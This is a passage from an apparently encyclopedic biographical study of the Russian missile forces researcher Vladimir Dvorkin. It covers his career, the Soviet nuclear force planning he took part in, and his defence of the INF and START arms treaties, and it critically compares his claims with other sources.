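# Vladimir Dvorkin: career and public positions of a Russian missile forces researcher

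## Education, military service and later posts

Vladimir Zinovievich Dvorkin (born 12 January 1936 in Leningrad) is a retired Russian major general and a specialist in strategic nuclear forces, the long-range nuclear weapons deployed on land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. As a young naval engineer he took part in tests of early Soviet submarine missiles. He then spent 39 years at the Defence Ministry's research institute for the land-based missile forces, which he headed from 1993 to 2001. Since then he has worked as a civilian researcher in Moscow and written about nuclear arms for the general public.

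People consult him mainly because of this background, since few authors on the subject have helped to plan a nuclear force. He also served as an expert adviser on four arms treaties with the United States: SALT II (1979), the INF Treaty (1987), START I (1991) and START II (1993). In retirement he has disagreed with the Russian authorities on several matters, including the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes.

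The Strategic Rocket Forces, formed in December 1959, are the branch of the Soviet, later Russian, armed forces that operates land-based strategic missiles. The Navy separately operates its own missiles on submarines. The Defence Ministry's 4th Central Research Institute, in Yubileyny just outside Moscow, does research for the Rocket Forces. Its staff work out what a new missile must be able to do, follow its development, and monitor the condition of missiles in service. IMEMO, the Primakov Institute of World Economy and International Relations, is a civilian institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences.

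Half a dozen organisations have published outlines of Dvorkin's career, but much of the text is the same. PIR Center's *Dvorkin, Vladimir Z* and Luxembourg Forum's *Dvorkin Vladimir* share whole sentences. Both credit him with "a significant contribution to formulating Soviet and Russian positions" in arms talks, and both describe him as co-author of "one of the most important documents" on Russia's strategic forces, without naming it. IMEMO's *Vladimir Dvorkin* lists him as a main author of several such documents, also unnamed. These texts most likely go back to one or two CVs from Dvorkin himself or his employers, so their agreement should not be treated as independent confirmation.

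The only scholarly biography of Dvorkin is *Интеллектуал на переднем крае обеспечения военной безопасности Отечества* ("An intellectual at the forefront of ensuring the military security of the Fatherland"), a 2023 article by Mikhail Strelets, a historian in Brest, Belarus. Strelets studies members of the Russian intellectual elite with roots in Belarus, and Dvorkin's father came from the Belarusian town of Zhlobin. According to Strelets, no professional historian had written about Dvorkin before. The article draws on Dvorkin's private archive, conversations with him and, at several points, Russian Wikipedia. Strelets calls Dvorkin "our hero" throughout and ends by proposing a display about him in the Zhlobin museum. The article's dates match those in the profiles and fill some gaps. Its assessments of Dvorkin's importance need more caution, because Strelets rarely compares them with anyone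 else's view.

### Naval schools and submarine missile tests

Dvorkin's father, Zinoviy Dvorkin, was an army construction engineer who rose to lieutenant general. Dvorkin told Strelets that his father had influenced him strongly, though he realised it only much later. Dvorkin went into the Navy. He attended a naval preparatory school in Engels, on the Volga, and then the Nakhimov school in Riga, one of the Soviet boarding schools that prepared boys for naval careers. In Leningrad he studied at the higher naval school for submariners and then in the missile faculty of the higher naval school for weapons engineers. He finished his training at the Black Sea Higher Naval School in Sevastopol in 1958. Strelets gives no dates for his earlier schooling.

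Strelets also credits him with 52 years of military service. Dvorkin retired in 2001, so the count must start in about 1949, when he was 13, and include his school years. He retired 43 years after graduating.

Submarine missiles were a very new field when Dvorkin took them up. The Soviet diesel boat B-67 made the world's first submarine launch of a ballistic missile on 16 September 1955, firing an R-11FM in the White Sea. Anatoliy Zapolskiy, a naval officer who was the operator in the launch team that day, recalls in *Missiles Take Off From the Sea* (1994) that even in 1956 a Soviet textbook on rocketry described ballistic missiles as too heavy and cumbersome to be of much use on ships of any kind.

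They thought so partly because a submarine rolls and moves under the missile, while on land a crew can stand it exactly upright and turn it precisely towards the target. The missile also had to stay ready for the whole voyage, since the order to fire could come at any time, and preparation for launch had to be short. Something had to hold the missile firmly on its launch stand and release it the moment the engine started, or the exhaust could wreck the periscopes and parts of the hull. The sailors lived next to the fuelled missile, so it had to remain safe in an accident or in combat.

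From 1958 to 1962, Dvorkin was a test engineer in the launch crews that tried out the solutions on real missiles at the State Central Naval Range, at Severodvinsk on the White Sea. A launch crew prepares the missile and its equipment, fires it and then works out what went right or wrong. The test engineer has to establish whether the weapon does what its designers promised before the Navy takes it into service. According to Zapolskiy, the Soviet programme also included voyages with fuelled missiles in the launch tubes, to see how they stood up to everyday use, and tests of whether the missile system could withstand a blast. In 1958, five submarines of the Northern and Pacific Fleets each fired a factory-produced missile, which completed the first stage of the programme.

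Most of the profiles link Dvorkin to two events of these years: the trials of the first Soviet nuclear-powered missile submarines and the first Soviet underwater launches of ballistic missiles. The European Leadership Network, a group of former officials and security experts, combines the two in its profile, which says he took part in "the first underwater Soviet nuclear rocket carriers, including the k-19 submarine". K-19 was the first of these submarines, but it had to surface before its crew could fire its R-13 missiles. According to Wikipedia's *Soviet submarine K-19*, the boat entered the water in April 1959 and the Navy commissioned it on 30 April 1961, so its trials fall within Dvorkin's four years at the range.

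The underwater launches were separate work and used other missiles. They mattered a great deal to the Navy because a submarine that has to surface to fire loses its concealment when concealment matters most. None of the profiles names the submarine or dates the launches.

Dvorkin's personal role in either case is hard to check. For this part of his career, Strelets cites only Dvorkin's own recollections, published in September 2020 in the Moscow military weekly *Nezavisimoye Voyennoye Obozreniye* under a title that means "The beginning of the era of strategic missile submarines". Few other sources exist because of secrecy. Zapolskiy managed to publish only two short newspaper pieces about the early launches, in 1965 and 1969, and had to leave most of the people in charge unnamed. Still, there is no obvious reason to doubt that Dvorkin was there. He was posted to the right range in the right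 years, and the claim is modest, since he was between 22 and 26 at the time and one engineer among many.

### From junior researcher to head of the 4th Institute

In 1962 Dvorkin moved from the Navy's missiles to those of the Strategic Rocket Forces. He joined the 4th Institute as a junior researcher, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Vladimir Dvorkin*, and stayed until he left the armed forces. He defended his doctoral dissertation in 1974 and headed a department during the 1970s, when he worked on the planning of missile forces and began to advise on arms treaties. He became a major general at 55, so in 1991 or the first days of 1992. He took over the institute in 1993 and headed it until 2001. By 1993 its main task was to keep the missile forces effective despite shrinking defence budgets and new treaty limits. Late in 1997 it absorbed units of two other military research institutes.

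The sources differ on his degree and on how much he has published.

| Source | Degree | Number of works |
|---|---|---|
| PIR Center | Doctor of Technical Sciences | more than 350 |
| IMEMO | Doctor of Sciences (Technology) | more than 400 |
| Strelets | Doctor of Technical Sciences | more than 500 |
| Carnegie Endowment | PhD in technical sciences | no figure |
| Luxembourg Forum | PhD in Military Sciences | no figure |

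Sources disagree about Dvorkin's degree mostly because of translation. The Soviet system had two research degrees: the candidate of sciences, roughly equivalent to a Western PhD, and the doctor of sciences, which required a further and more demanding dissertation. Dvorkin holds the higher degree, so "PhD" understates his qualification. "Military Sciences" looks like a mistake, because the institute where he works and his biographer both say the degree is in technical sciences.

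Dvorkin's works number several hundred, but the exact total is uncertain. Nobody has published a full list, and the available counts may come from different years. They may also differ from a full total because it is unclear whether they include the institute's internal reports, many of which are still secret. An exact total would be of limited use anyway, since a co-authored pamphlet and a book may each count as one work.

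His state awards are the Order of the Red Star (his first), the Order of the Red Banner of Labour, the Order for Military Merit and the Order of Merit for the Fatherland, fourth class. In 1993, the year he became head of the institute, he received an honorary state title for distinguished work in science and technology. He belongs to several professional academies, including the Russian Academy of Missile and Artillery Sciences and the Academy of Military Sciences. No profile lists him as a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, the separate national academy to which IMEMO belongs. According to Strelets, he has trained four doctors and eleven candidates of sciences, who make up what Russians call his "scientific school".

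### IMEMO, Carnegie and other civilian posts

Dvorkin went straight from the armed forces to IMEMO in 2001, where he is chief research fellow at the Center for International Security. Alexey Arbatov, a historian and arms control specialist, heads the center and has written and edited several studies with him. At the 4th Institute, Dvorkin had written for ministers and commanders, largely in secret. The move let him publish under his own name, but Strelets, who admires him, concedes that it left him far fewer ways of reaching the military leadership.

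Alongside this job, he joined the advisory board of the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank that works on nuclear non-proliferation, in 2003. He also chairs the organising committee of the International Luxembourg Forum, a non-governmental body that brings together experts on non-proliferation and the reduction of nuclear arsenals. The forum grew out of a conference on preventing nuclear catastrophe held in Luxembourg on 24 and 25 May 2007.

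Dvorkin was also a distinguished military fellow in the Nonproliferation Program of the Carnegie Moscow Center, the Russian branch of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institution. This is the least well dated of his posts. The center's website has carried two undated versions of *Vladimir Dvorkin*. The older one lists him as a current fellow, and the later one says he held the post "formerly". The change may reflect the end of his appointment or the closure of the center, which had to close after the Russian Justice Ministry cancelled its registration in April 2022, a few weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

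On 12 January 2026, Dvorkin was still chief research fellow at IMEMO and still on the PIR Center's advisory board, according to the center's notice *Vladimir Dvorkin celebrates his 90th birthday* (2026). Arbatov, who turned 75 on 17 January, was still head of the Center for International Security, according to PIR Center's *Alexey Arbatov celebrates his 75th birthday* (2026).

The birthday notice includes a message from Evgeny Buzhinskiy, a retired lieutenant general who chairs the PIR Center's executive board. Buzhinskiy credits Dvorkin with a fundamental part in the arms treaties and in the founding documents of Russia's missile forces, and with educating a generation of specialists. A birthday greeting is weak evidence for these claims, but it does show that at least one senior figure from the Russian military still publicly respected Dvorkin at 90, although Buzhinskiy wrote only about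 his service to the state and not his disagreements with it.

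## Planning the missile forces at the 4th Institute

The staff of the 4th Institute built mathematical models of nuclear war and used them to advise on which missiles to develop, how many to deploy and how to test them. Strelets credits Dvorkin and his team with the theory behind these models. He writes that the institute used the models to justify research and development plans, the make-up of the Rocket Forces and of the strategic nuclear forces as a whole, the technical requirements for missiles, test programmes and draft state armament programmes. He took this list from an online who's who of the Rocket Forces and does not describe any of the models.

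Interviews with retired Soviet officials give a better idea of the work. John Hines, a former American army officer who had analysed Soviet strategy for the US government, went to Moscow after the Cold War to ask about Soviet planning. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) includes his notes of a conversation with Dvorkin on 24 June 1993.

### From models to missiles

Dvorkin told Hines that the institute normally assumed an American first strike, both in its models and in testing. The Soviet side would then have to fire back with whatever survived, or launch before the American warheads landed, which Soviet officers called a "retaliatory-meeting strike". *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes an interview with Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Rocket Forces, who said that all the calculations for building up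 the force rested on this kind of strike. He said the target was to destroy 40 to 45 per cent of the American gross domestic product, which would count as unacceptable damage.

The size of the force then depends on what share of the missiles will hit their targets. Vitalii Kataev, who dealt with missile programmes in the Communist Party's Central Committee, described to Hines a Soviet rating that multiplied several factors, including the missile's reliability, the strength of its silo and the ability of the control systems to work after a nuclear attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 per cent of missiles survive the first strike, 90 per cent of those launch properly and 90 per cent of those hit their targets. That gives about 65 hits per 100 missiles (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9), so planners who need 650 hits must have about 1,000 missiles. If stronger silos raise survival to 95 per cent,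 planners need about 845 missiles.

According to Dvorkin, early Soviet silos were very vulnerable because they could withstand a pressure of only 2 kilograms per square centimetre. In the 1970s the Soviet Union strengthened its silos, some of them to withstand 400 kilograms per square centimetre. He said vulnerability was also the reason for the work on mobile ICBMs that began in the 1960s, since an enemy cannot easily aim at a moving launcher.

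Flight tests then had to show whether a new missile met the requirements. Dvorkin returned to this subject in retirement with a 2020 article on how to work out a ballistic missile's behaviour in flight from test results. In a 2018 article, he proposed measuring a weapon's technical level by comparing its effectiveness with that of the best equivalent in the world. The last step was the state armament programme, the government's plan for what to develop and buy.

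Dvorkin told Hines that in the early 1980s Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, asked the institute to model an attack on American missile silos with ICBMs on a depressed trajectory, a lower and flatter path than usual. Such a flight can be shorter and leave the enemy less time to react. The staff found that the missiles' angle of arrival would make them not very effective against silos, and recommended against the idea. Hines did not record what Ustinov did with the advice.

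The institute did not know about all Soviet nuclear planning, however. Dvorkin said that to his knowledge it had never studied selective nuclear strikes, meaning attacks with a few missiles instead of the whole force. Andrian Danilevich, a General Staff officer who had spent years on Soviet war planning, told Hines that his colleagues had designed such options, including one with six missiles aimed at Europe and two at the United States. They had kept this work from outside institutes, and normally from the Rocket Forces' own command, so Dvorkin's answer was probably honest.

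### How much the advice counted

In the 1960s a scientific committee of the Rocket Forces backed a proposal for mobile missiles, but Marshal Andrei Grechko, Ustinov's predecessor as defence minister, disbanded the committee and stopped the project, according to Kataev. A sound military argument had not been enough to get the missiles built, and mobile ICBMs eventually went ahead largely because the arms industry wanted them. Dvorkin may still be right that they were meant to survive an attack.

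Hines concludes that industry had more say than the military over what the Soviet Union produced, especially after Ustinov, who had spent his career running arms production, became defence minister in 1976. Makhmut Gareev, a former deputy chief of the General Staff, told Hines that modelling by military and industrial institutes had "not really" affected decisions at the top, "because nothing ever changed."

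Efim Liuboshits, a colleague of Dvorkin's who had worked at the 4th Institute for over 30 years, made a similar complaint in public. He wrote in the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* in 1991 that studies from 1979 had found ten times as many missiles in storage as the forces needed for alert duty. Factories had kept delivering missiles that the Defence Ministry had not ordered. Kataev recalled that the director of one missile plant asked Ustinov to take a few dozen more. Ustinov asked what he would do with them, and the director asked how else he was to feed his workers. Ustinov took the missiles.

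Retired officers had an interest in blaming industry for the waste, and Danilevich told Hines that the General Staff had the decisive say in military-technical policy. But Kataev's testimony is harder to dismiss because he came from the party department that oversaw the arms industry.

The dispute involving Dvorkin had a close precedent in the early 1970s, when Soviet analysts modelled a nuclear war in Europe and found that using even 2 per cent of the available weapons would halt all operations for two days. This undermined the case for modernising the nuclear forces intended for Europe. The General Staff accepted the findings, according to Vitalii Tsygichko, a military analyst who knew the work, but the Central Committee rejected them and ordered the modernisation to proceed.

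### The Pioneer and Boevik

The main product of that modernisation was the Pioneer, which NATO called the SS-20. A Moscow institute under the designer Alexander Nadiradze started work on it in 1971, and flight tests began on 21 September 1974, according to Missilery.info. RussianSpaceWeb dates the first deployment, near Petrikov in Belarus, to August 1976 and counts 441 launchers by 1986. The Pioneer used solid fuel and travelled on a mobile launcher. *The Development of the SS-20* (Cant, 1998) describes a missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres and three 150-kiloton warheads, each able to land within 400 metres of its target. It could reach all of Western Europe from deep inside the Soviet Union.

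Officially, the Soviet Union needed the Pioneer to replace the R-12 and R-14, older missiles at fixed and poorly protected sites. This argument was reasonable, and Air & Space Forces Magazine also describes the old missiles as slow, liquid-fuelled and not very accurate. But it does not explain why the new missile had to carry three warheads, or why the country needed so many of them. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the change gave the Soviet Union about three times as many warheads as the older force had.

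According to the account that Strelets quotes, Dvorkin, then a department head at the institute, considered this planning irrational. He argued for a different mobile system, Boevik, with a single-warhead missile. The Rocket Forces would introduce it gradually as they withdrew the R-12 and R-14. The country's leaders did not adopt his proposal. On this account, Boevik would have been much cheaper, and the Soviet Union could have avoided the large American deployment in Europe that followed.

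With three warheads per missile, 441 launchers would have fired 1,323 warheads in a single salvo, compared with 441 for single-warhead missiles. Boevik would have dealt with the problem the government talked about in public, the state of the old missiles.

It would have been less suited to another of the General Staff's purposes. Gelii Batenin, a retired Soviet general, told Hines that the Pioneer served as an umbrella for a conventional offensive deep into Western Europe. Soviet planners hoped that NATO, facing such a strong nuclear force, would hesitate to use nuclear weapons first. Planners who thought this way had a reason to want more warheads than a simple replacement required.

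The claim about cost is plausible but comes without figures. Fewer warheads and slower production should have saved money, but Nadiradze had based the Pioneer on two stages of an existing ICBM, and Boevik might have needed its own development programme. The saving depends largely on when Dvorkin made his proposal, which Strelets dates only to the 1970s. If he made it after September 1974, the Pioneer was already flying. A single warhead was no great technical obstacle, since CSIS's *RSD-10 Pioneer (SS-20)* lists a version of the Pioneer with one large warhead.

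His claim about the American missiles is more important and harder to judge. On 12 December 1979, NATO ministers decided to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missile launchers and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe from December 1983, unless talks with Moscow produced a settlement first. CSIS, an American think tank, calls the wide-scale deployment of the Pioneer a key driver of this decision, which supports Dvorkin's claim.

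According to Cant, the Pioneer caused considerable concern in NATO, but in 1977 the United States had little wish to modernise its own nuclear forces in Europe, despite knowing about the missile. The pressure to do so came from Western Europe, above all West Germany. European governments worried that Washington might make a deal with Moscow without them and lose interest in defending them. President Carter's handling of the neutron bomb, a proposed new weapon for Europe, had made them doubt him further. Cant argues that political necessity within the alliance outweighed doubts about whether NATO needed the new missiles militarily. Boevik would have removed none of these worries. The new missile would also have been mobile, which was part of what made the Pioneer so hard for NATO to find and destroy.

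The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered to stop at 120 Pioneers if NATO gave up the American missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but NATO went ahead anyway. This is some evidence against Dvorkin's view, although a promise to stop building when many missiles are already in place is much less reassuring than never starting a build-up. Several NATO members, notably the Netherlands and Belgium, hesitated before the vote, according to the magazine, and a smaller Soviet force would have given them a better argument for refusing. Boevik could therefore have made the American deployment smaller or less likely, but the evidence does not show that it would have prevented the deployment.

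Dvorkin's account of the danger that followed is better supported. Kataev told Hines and colleagues that Soviet officials thought the Pershing II could only be meant to strike the leadership in Moscow, because it could not reach most Soviet missiles. Kataev's department in the Central Committee regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period and kept someone on duty every night. The INF Treaty later removed both the Pioneers and the American missiles.

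The whole Boevik story seems to come from Dvorkin himself. Strelets introduces it as a case known from declassified documents, but the passage he quotes comes from a February 2019 article on the website of Yabloko, a Russian liberal party. PIR Center lists an article with the same title among Dvorkin's publications. The Yabloko article appeared some forty years after the events, when the outcome of the deployment was well known. According to the passage, he argued for Boevik at the time, but the remark about the American missiles reads like a later judgement and does not show that he warned of NATO's reaction in the 1970s. An institute paper from those years could settle the matter, if one survives and becomes public.

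### Head of the institute, 1993 to 2001

Dvorkin was already director when Hines interviewed him in June 1993. The interview is one of the few records of his views from this period. Asked whether the Soviet Union had a policy of nuclear deterrence, he said he and his colleagues had not used the word. They had spoken of "not allowing" the United States to believe that it could strike first without suffering a devastating blow in return, or that it could do as it liked in Europe. In practice, this is close to what Western writers call deterrence.

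Dvorkin's profiles mention unnamed programme documents, which may date from these years. Strelets also links him to documents that guide the strategic nuclear forces and the Rocket Forces, and says they set out the principle of equal security for both sides in disarmament. Strelets gives no titles or dates, and cites another profile from the Council on Foreign and Defence Policy, a Russian association of foreign policy specialists.

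A biographical note to an article by Dvorkin in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* describes him as "a main drafter of the nuclear weapons section of the Russian military doctrine", the official statement of how the country expects to use its armed forces. The note does not give the year of the doctrine. Russia adopted its first post-Soviet doctrine in November 1993 and replaced it in April 2000. Dvorkin headed the institute on both occasions, so he may have worked on either or both. The third, adopted in 2010, is less likely because he was a civilian researcher by then. The government would naturally have consulted the head of this institute about nuclear weapons, but many people work on such texts and nobody has published the drafts, so it is unclear which ideas were his.

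There is even less evidence about his advice on the future of the Rocket Forces. The military reform of 1997 put the military space forces under their command, and that year Dvorkin's institute absorbed units from two other institutes, one of which had worked on space. In 2000 the defence minister, Igor Sergeyev, a former commander of the Rocket Forces, clashed with Anatoly Kvashnin, the Chief of the General Staff, who wanted to cut the Rocket Forces sharply. Dvorkin's institute worked for the Rocket Forces, so it had an interest in the outcome, but neither Strelets nor the profiles report what he or his staff recommended.

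## Advising on the arms treaties and defending them

Dvorkin advised on four treaties between Moscow and Washington, two of which took effect. Leonid Brezhnev and Jimmy Carter signed SALT II in June 1979. It set an initial limit of 2,400 on each side's strategic missile launchers and heavy bombers, but the United States never ratified it. Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. It eliminated Soviet and American ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and was in force from June 1988 to August 2019.

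START I, signed on 31 July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. It entered into force in December 1994 and expired in December 2009. START II, signed in January 1993, would have lowered the limit to 3,500 warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. It never entered into force.

### What an expert adviser did

According to CNA (2024), an American defence research organisation, the Foreign Ministry leads Russian delegations, while officers and specialists give technical advice. An adviser cannot agree to anything on the government's behalf. He works out how a proposed limit would affect the country's missiles and tells the people who write the negotiators' instructions.

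In the Soviet Union those people came from five bodies, the Central Committee, the Defence Ministry, the Foreign Ministry, the KGB and the Military-Industrial Commission. Yuri Nazarkin, who headed the Soviet delegation to the START I talks, recalls in a 2001 memoir that the heads of all five had to sign a proposal before it went to the Politburo. In Geneva, the delegations split into subgroups on topics such as inspections, throw-weight (the load a missile can carry) and telemetry (the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight). Throw-weight and telemetry were close to the 4th Institute's ordinary work.

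Nazarkin also describes what could happen without such help. In February 1990, Gorbachev gave his military adviser, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a few hours to find a compromise on air-launched cruise missiles. The military and Foreign Ministry experts were busy in other meetings with the Americans. Akhromeyev produced an offer, and the Americans were ready to accept all but one point. However, the offer had flaws, and Moscow disowned it within two months.

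Little is recorded about Dvorkin's own part. Profiles by PIR Center and others describe him as an expert who helped prepare the four treaties, but do not specify which questions he handled. Strelets writes that an attentive reader can sense Dvorkin's hand in individual articles of the treaties, but he does not identify those articles. Nazarkin does not mention Dvorkin, though he names few people below the level of ministers and heads of delegation. Dvorkin most likely advised on technical matters from the institute, and probably had more influence by the early 1990s than in the 1970s, when he ran one department.

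Advisers were also loyal to their own services. According to Nazarkin, once cuts had become unavoidable, the missile forces, the submariners and the air force each tried to shift them on to the others. Dvorkin's institute served the Rocket Forces, which had a great deal to lose, and the treaties he defends today included cuts to that service's missiles.

### Comparing unequal forces

Strelets also credits Dvorkin with criteria for judging the balance between Soviet and American strategic nuclear forces, and writes that leaders, ministers and diplomats of both countries took them into account. He does not say what the criteria were. Soviet officials plausibly used them, but nothing else supports the claim about the Americans.

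Negotiators needed criteria because the Soviet Union relied mainly on land-based missiles, while the United States was stronger at sea and in the air. Bombers were also especially hard to count, because one aircraft can carry very different loads. According to Nazarkin, in September 1990 the United States had 189 bombers equipped to carry a total of 3,012 long-range nuclear cruise missiles, and the Soviet Union had 99 equipped to carry 1,254.

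American negotiators at first wanted to count ten cruise missiles per bomber on both sides. The United States would then have declared 1,890 missiles and had room for another 1,122 outside the limit. The Soviet Union would have declared 990 and had room for another 264. The rule would have given the United States room for 858 more uncounted missiles than the Soviet Union. In the final treaty, each of the first 150 American bombers counted as ten warheads and each of the first 180 Soviet bombers as eight. Any further bombers counted at their full capacity.

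Dvorkin's later work suggests how he compares forces. *Preserving Strategic Stability Amid U.S.-Russian Confrontation* (2019) starts from the definition of strategic stability that Gorbachev and George H. W. Bush agreed on in June 1990, which is that neither side should have an incentive to strike first. For Dvorkin this means that neither side's defences can stop the other's retaliation, that each missile carries fewer warheads, and that the weapons can survive an attack. Two forces of equal size may therefore still be dangerous if one is easy to destroy. This fits the institute's earlier modelling of an American first strike, but he may have used different criteria in the Soviet period.

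### The INF Treaty

Strelets writes that Dvorkin has put much effort into arguing with Russians who think only the Americans gained from the four treaties. These critics' case against the INF Treaty begins with the number of missiles each side destroyed, which *A Russian View of the U.S. INF Withdrawal* (2019) lists by type.

| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range ballistic | 809 | 234 |
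| Shorter-range ballistic | 957 | 169 |
| Cruise | 80 | 443 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The Soviet total includes 654 Pioneers. If each of them carried three warheads and every other missile carried one, the Soviet Union gave up missiles carrying 3,154 warheads and the United States gave up missiles carrying 846. That ratio is slightly higher than the three to one that critics usually cite. They add that China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel all have missiles of the kind Russia had to renounce. Vladimir Putin shared some of these doubts, and in June 2013 he called the Soviet decision "questionable at best", as Mizin (2018) recounts in *Saving the INF Treaty*.

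Dvorkin accepts the numbers but replies that Moscow traded quantity for quality. The American Pershing II was very accurate, and its warhead could penetrate the ground before exploding. By his figures it needed only eight to ten minutes to reach its targets, so it threatened the protected command posts in Moscow. American cruise missiles were accurate too, and hard for Soviet air defences to detect. The American missiles could strike deep inside the Soviet Union, while the Soviet ones could not reach the United States.

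His point about the Soviet missiles is correct for all of the United States except Alaska, which is much closer to Soviet territory. The START negotiators defined an ICBM as a land-based missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres because, Nazarkin explains, that is the shortest distance between the mainland territories of the two countries. Russia Matters puts the Pioneer's range at just over 5,000 kilometres, and other estimates are lower.

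The claim about Moscow is less certain. The United States gave the Pershing II's range as about 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the bases in south-western Germany, about 2,000 kilometres away. Soviet officials put the range at about 2,500 kilometres, which would have been enough. According to the Warsaw Institute, Ustinov told the Politburo that the missile could reach Moscow in six minutes. That would require an average speed of more than 5.5 kilometres per second, which is too fast for a weapon of this range. Dvorkin's estimate of eight to ten minutes is more realistic, but he does not discuss the dispute over range.

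The Pershing II's range matters because Dvorkin's argument depends on both accuracy and speed. Cruise missiles could reach Moscow from Western Europe, but they would have taken hours. If the Pershing II could not reach Moscow, the treaty did less to protect the Soviet leadership than he suggests, though it still removed a fast and accurate weapon that could hit other military sites in the western Soviet Union. Soviet planners also could not safely rely on an American statement about the missile's range, since a modest improvement would have put Moscow within reach.

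Dvorkin answers the complaint about Russia's neighbours by saying that Russian ICBMs and air-launched cruise missiles can hit the same targets as the missiles Moscow gave up. This is true, but when he wrote it in 2019 a treaty still limited Russia's ICBMs, so any that Moscow assigned to targets in Asia were unavailable against the United States.

Dvorkin has the better case on whether the exchange was fair, though this is a matter of judgement. The Soviet Union gave up missiles that mostly threatened America's allies, while the United States gave up missiles that threatened Soviet territory. Removing that threat was very valuable to Moscow, even though it gave up two missiles for each American one. Gorbachev may still have been able to get better terms, and Dvorkin thought the country should never have built many of the missiles it gave up.

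### START I and the heavy missiles

The main complaint about START I concerns the R-36, the largest Soviet ICBM, which NATO called the SS-18. The treaty cut the number of these missiles from 308 to 154 and, at ten warheads each, their warheads from 3,080 to 1,540. The heaviest American ICBM, the MX, could carry less than half the payload of an R-36.

Oleg Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary for defence, had a broader objection. According to Nazarkin, he argued in March 1990 that the treaty would widen the American lead in warheads from 1.4 to 1 to 1.93 to 1. The rules for counting bombers explain only part of this increase. Nazarkin puts the American advantage from the rules then under discussion at more than 2,100 warheads, but 8,100 against 6,000 is a ratio of only 1.35 to 1. Baklanov must have counted other weapons or assumed the Soviet Union would not fill its quota. The suspicion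 behind his complaint has some scholarly support. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes recent work on the SALT talks of the 1970s that presents American policy as much more competitive than the usual account of arms control suggests.

Dvorkin answered the complaint about the R-36 in a January 2009 interview with the Russian website Stoletie, which Strelets quotes. He agreed that Moscow had halved its most powerful missiles, but said that the Americans had made several concessions in return. The Soviet Union was then America's equal in military power and influence, he said, so the concessions were practically equal. The quoted passage does not list them, but Nazarkin's memoir contains several that fit:

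- In 1989, the United States dropped its demand for a ban on mobile ICBMs. The Soviet Union had 321 of them in September 1990, and the United States had none.
- In May 1990, it accepted 600 kilometres as the range above which an air-launched nuclear cruise missile counted as long-range. It had started at 1,500.
- In October 1990, it stopped insisting on a ban on test flights and modernisation of heavy missiles, which would have made the remaining 154 unusable over time.
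- In January 1991, it gave up a proposed sub-limit of 3,000 warheads on ICBMs, where the Soviet Union was strongest.

Dvorkin is right that the Americans made concessions, but it is harder to agree that the two sides' concessions were practically equal. On three of the four points, the United States withdrew a demand for limits on Soviet missiles, while the Soviet Union gave up missiles it already had. Moscow had also agreed in 1986, years before most of these concessions, to halve the R-36 force. Still, the mobile missiles were valuable. Dvorkin regards them as the part of the force most likely to survive an attack, and a ban would have eliminated more than 600 warheads, including ten on each of 33 missiles. The United States had to make large cuts too. Nazarkin estimates that both sides reduced their strategic arsenals by 35 to 40 per cent.

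Dvorkin's appeal to Soviet power is his weakest argument. Igor Belousov, who headed the Military-Industrial Commission, told colleagues in 1990 that the country needed START I like bread and air because the economy could not support another arms race. He added that nuclear weapons would deter an attack even if the West had twice as many. Belousov's argument is a better defence of the treaty than Dvorkin's because it does not depend on the two sides having given up the same amount.

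### START II

The case against START II was stronger, and some supporters of START I agreed with it. Nazarkin, who negotiated START I and defends it, complains that START II gave the Americans everything they could only dream of in 1990. The treaty would have eliminated the remaining R-36s and every other land-based missile with several warheads, while the United States could keep such missiles on submarines, where most of its warheads were.

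Members of the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, also objected to the rules for removing warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* (2000). A country could keep a missile by reducing it to one warhead, but it could normally remove no more than four. The United States could therefore keep most of its multiple-warhead ICBMs, which carried three, while Russia would have had to destroy most of its own, which carried ten. Critics feared that Russia would be left with about 1,500 warheads because it could not afford hundreds of new single-warhead missiles. The United States had made an exception late in 1992 that let Russia keep 105 missiles of a smaller type with one warhead each.

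The Russian government replied that the old missiles would wear out by 2007 anyway, and that without a treaty only the American force would stay large. It also hoped that a START III treaty would lower the limit to between 2,000 and 2,500 warheads, which Russia could afford. The prediction about the old missiles was wrong in at least one important case, since Dvorkin still listed the Voevoda, a version of the R-36, in Russia's arsenal in 2019.

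Strelets includes START II among the treaties that Dvorkin defends, but neither he nor the profiles give Dvorkin's view of its ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Dvorkin's idea of strategic stability suggests that he accepted the principle. If a missile in a silo carries ten warheads, an enemy can destroy all ten with one or two of its own, so the enemy has a reason to strike first and the owner has a reason to fire early. An enemy gains nothing by attacking a missile with one warhead. The institute probably supported ratification too. It worked for Igor Sergeyev and Vladimir Yakovlev, successive commanders of the Rocket Forces, and Congressional Research Service analysts list both men among the treaty's supporters.

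The Duma approved START II on 14 April 2000, on condition that the United States ratify the 1997 agreements on missile defence, which the US Senate never did. In June 2002 the United States withdrew from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and the next day Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II.

### Trying to save the INF Treaty

By then Russian leaders had also begun to question the INF Treaty, and from 2013 American media reported that Russia was breaking it. Some suspected that the violation involved the Rubezh, a new missile Russia had tested over an intermediate distance. Dvorkin replied in *About the Complaints Made Regarding Russia's Alleged Violations of Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (2013) that the Rubezh had also flown an intercontinental distance, which made it an ICBM, and that countries had always tested ICBMs at shorter ranges too.

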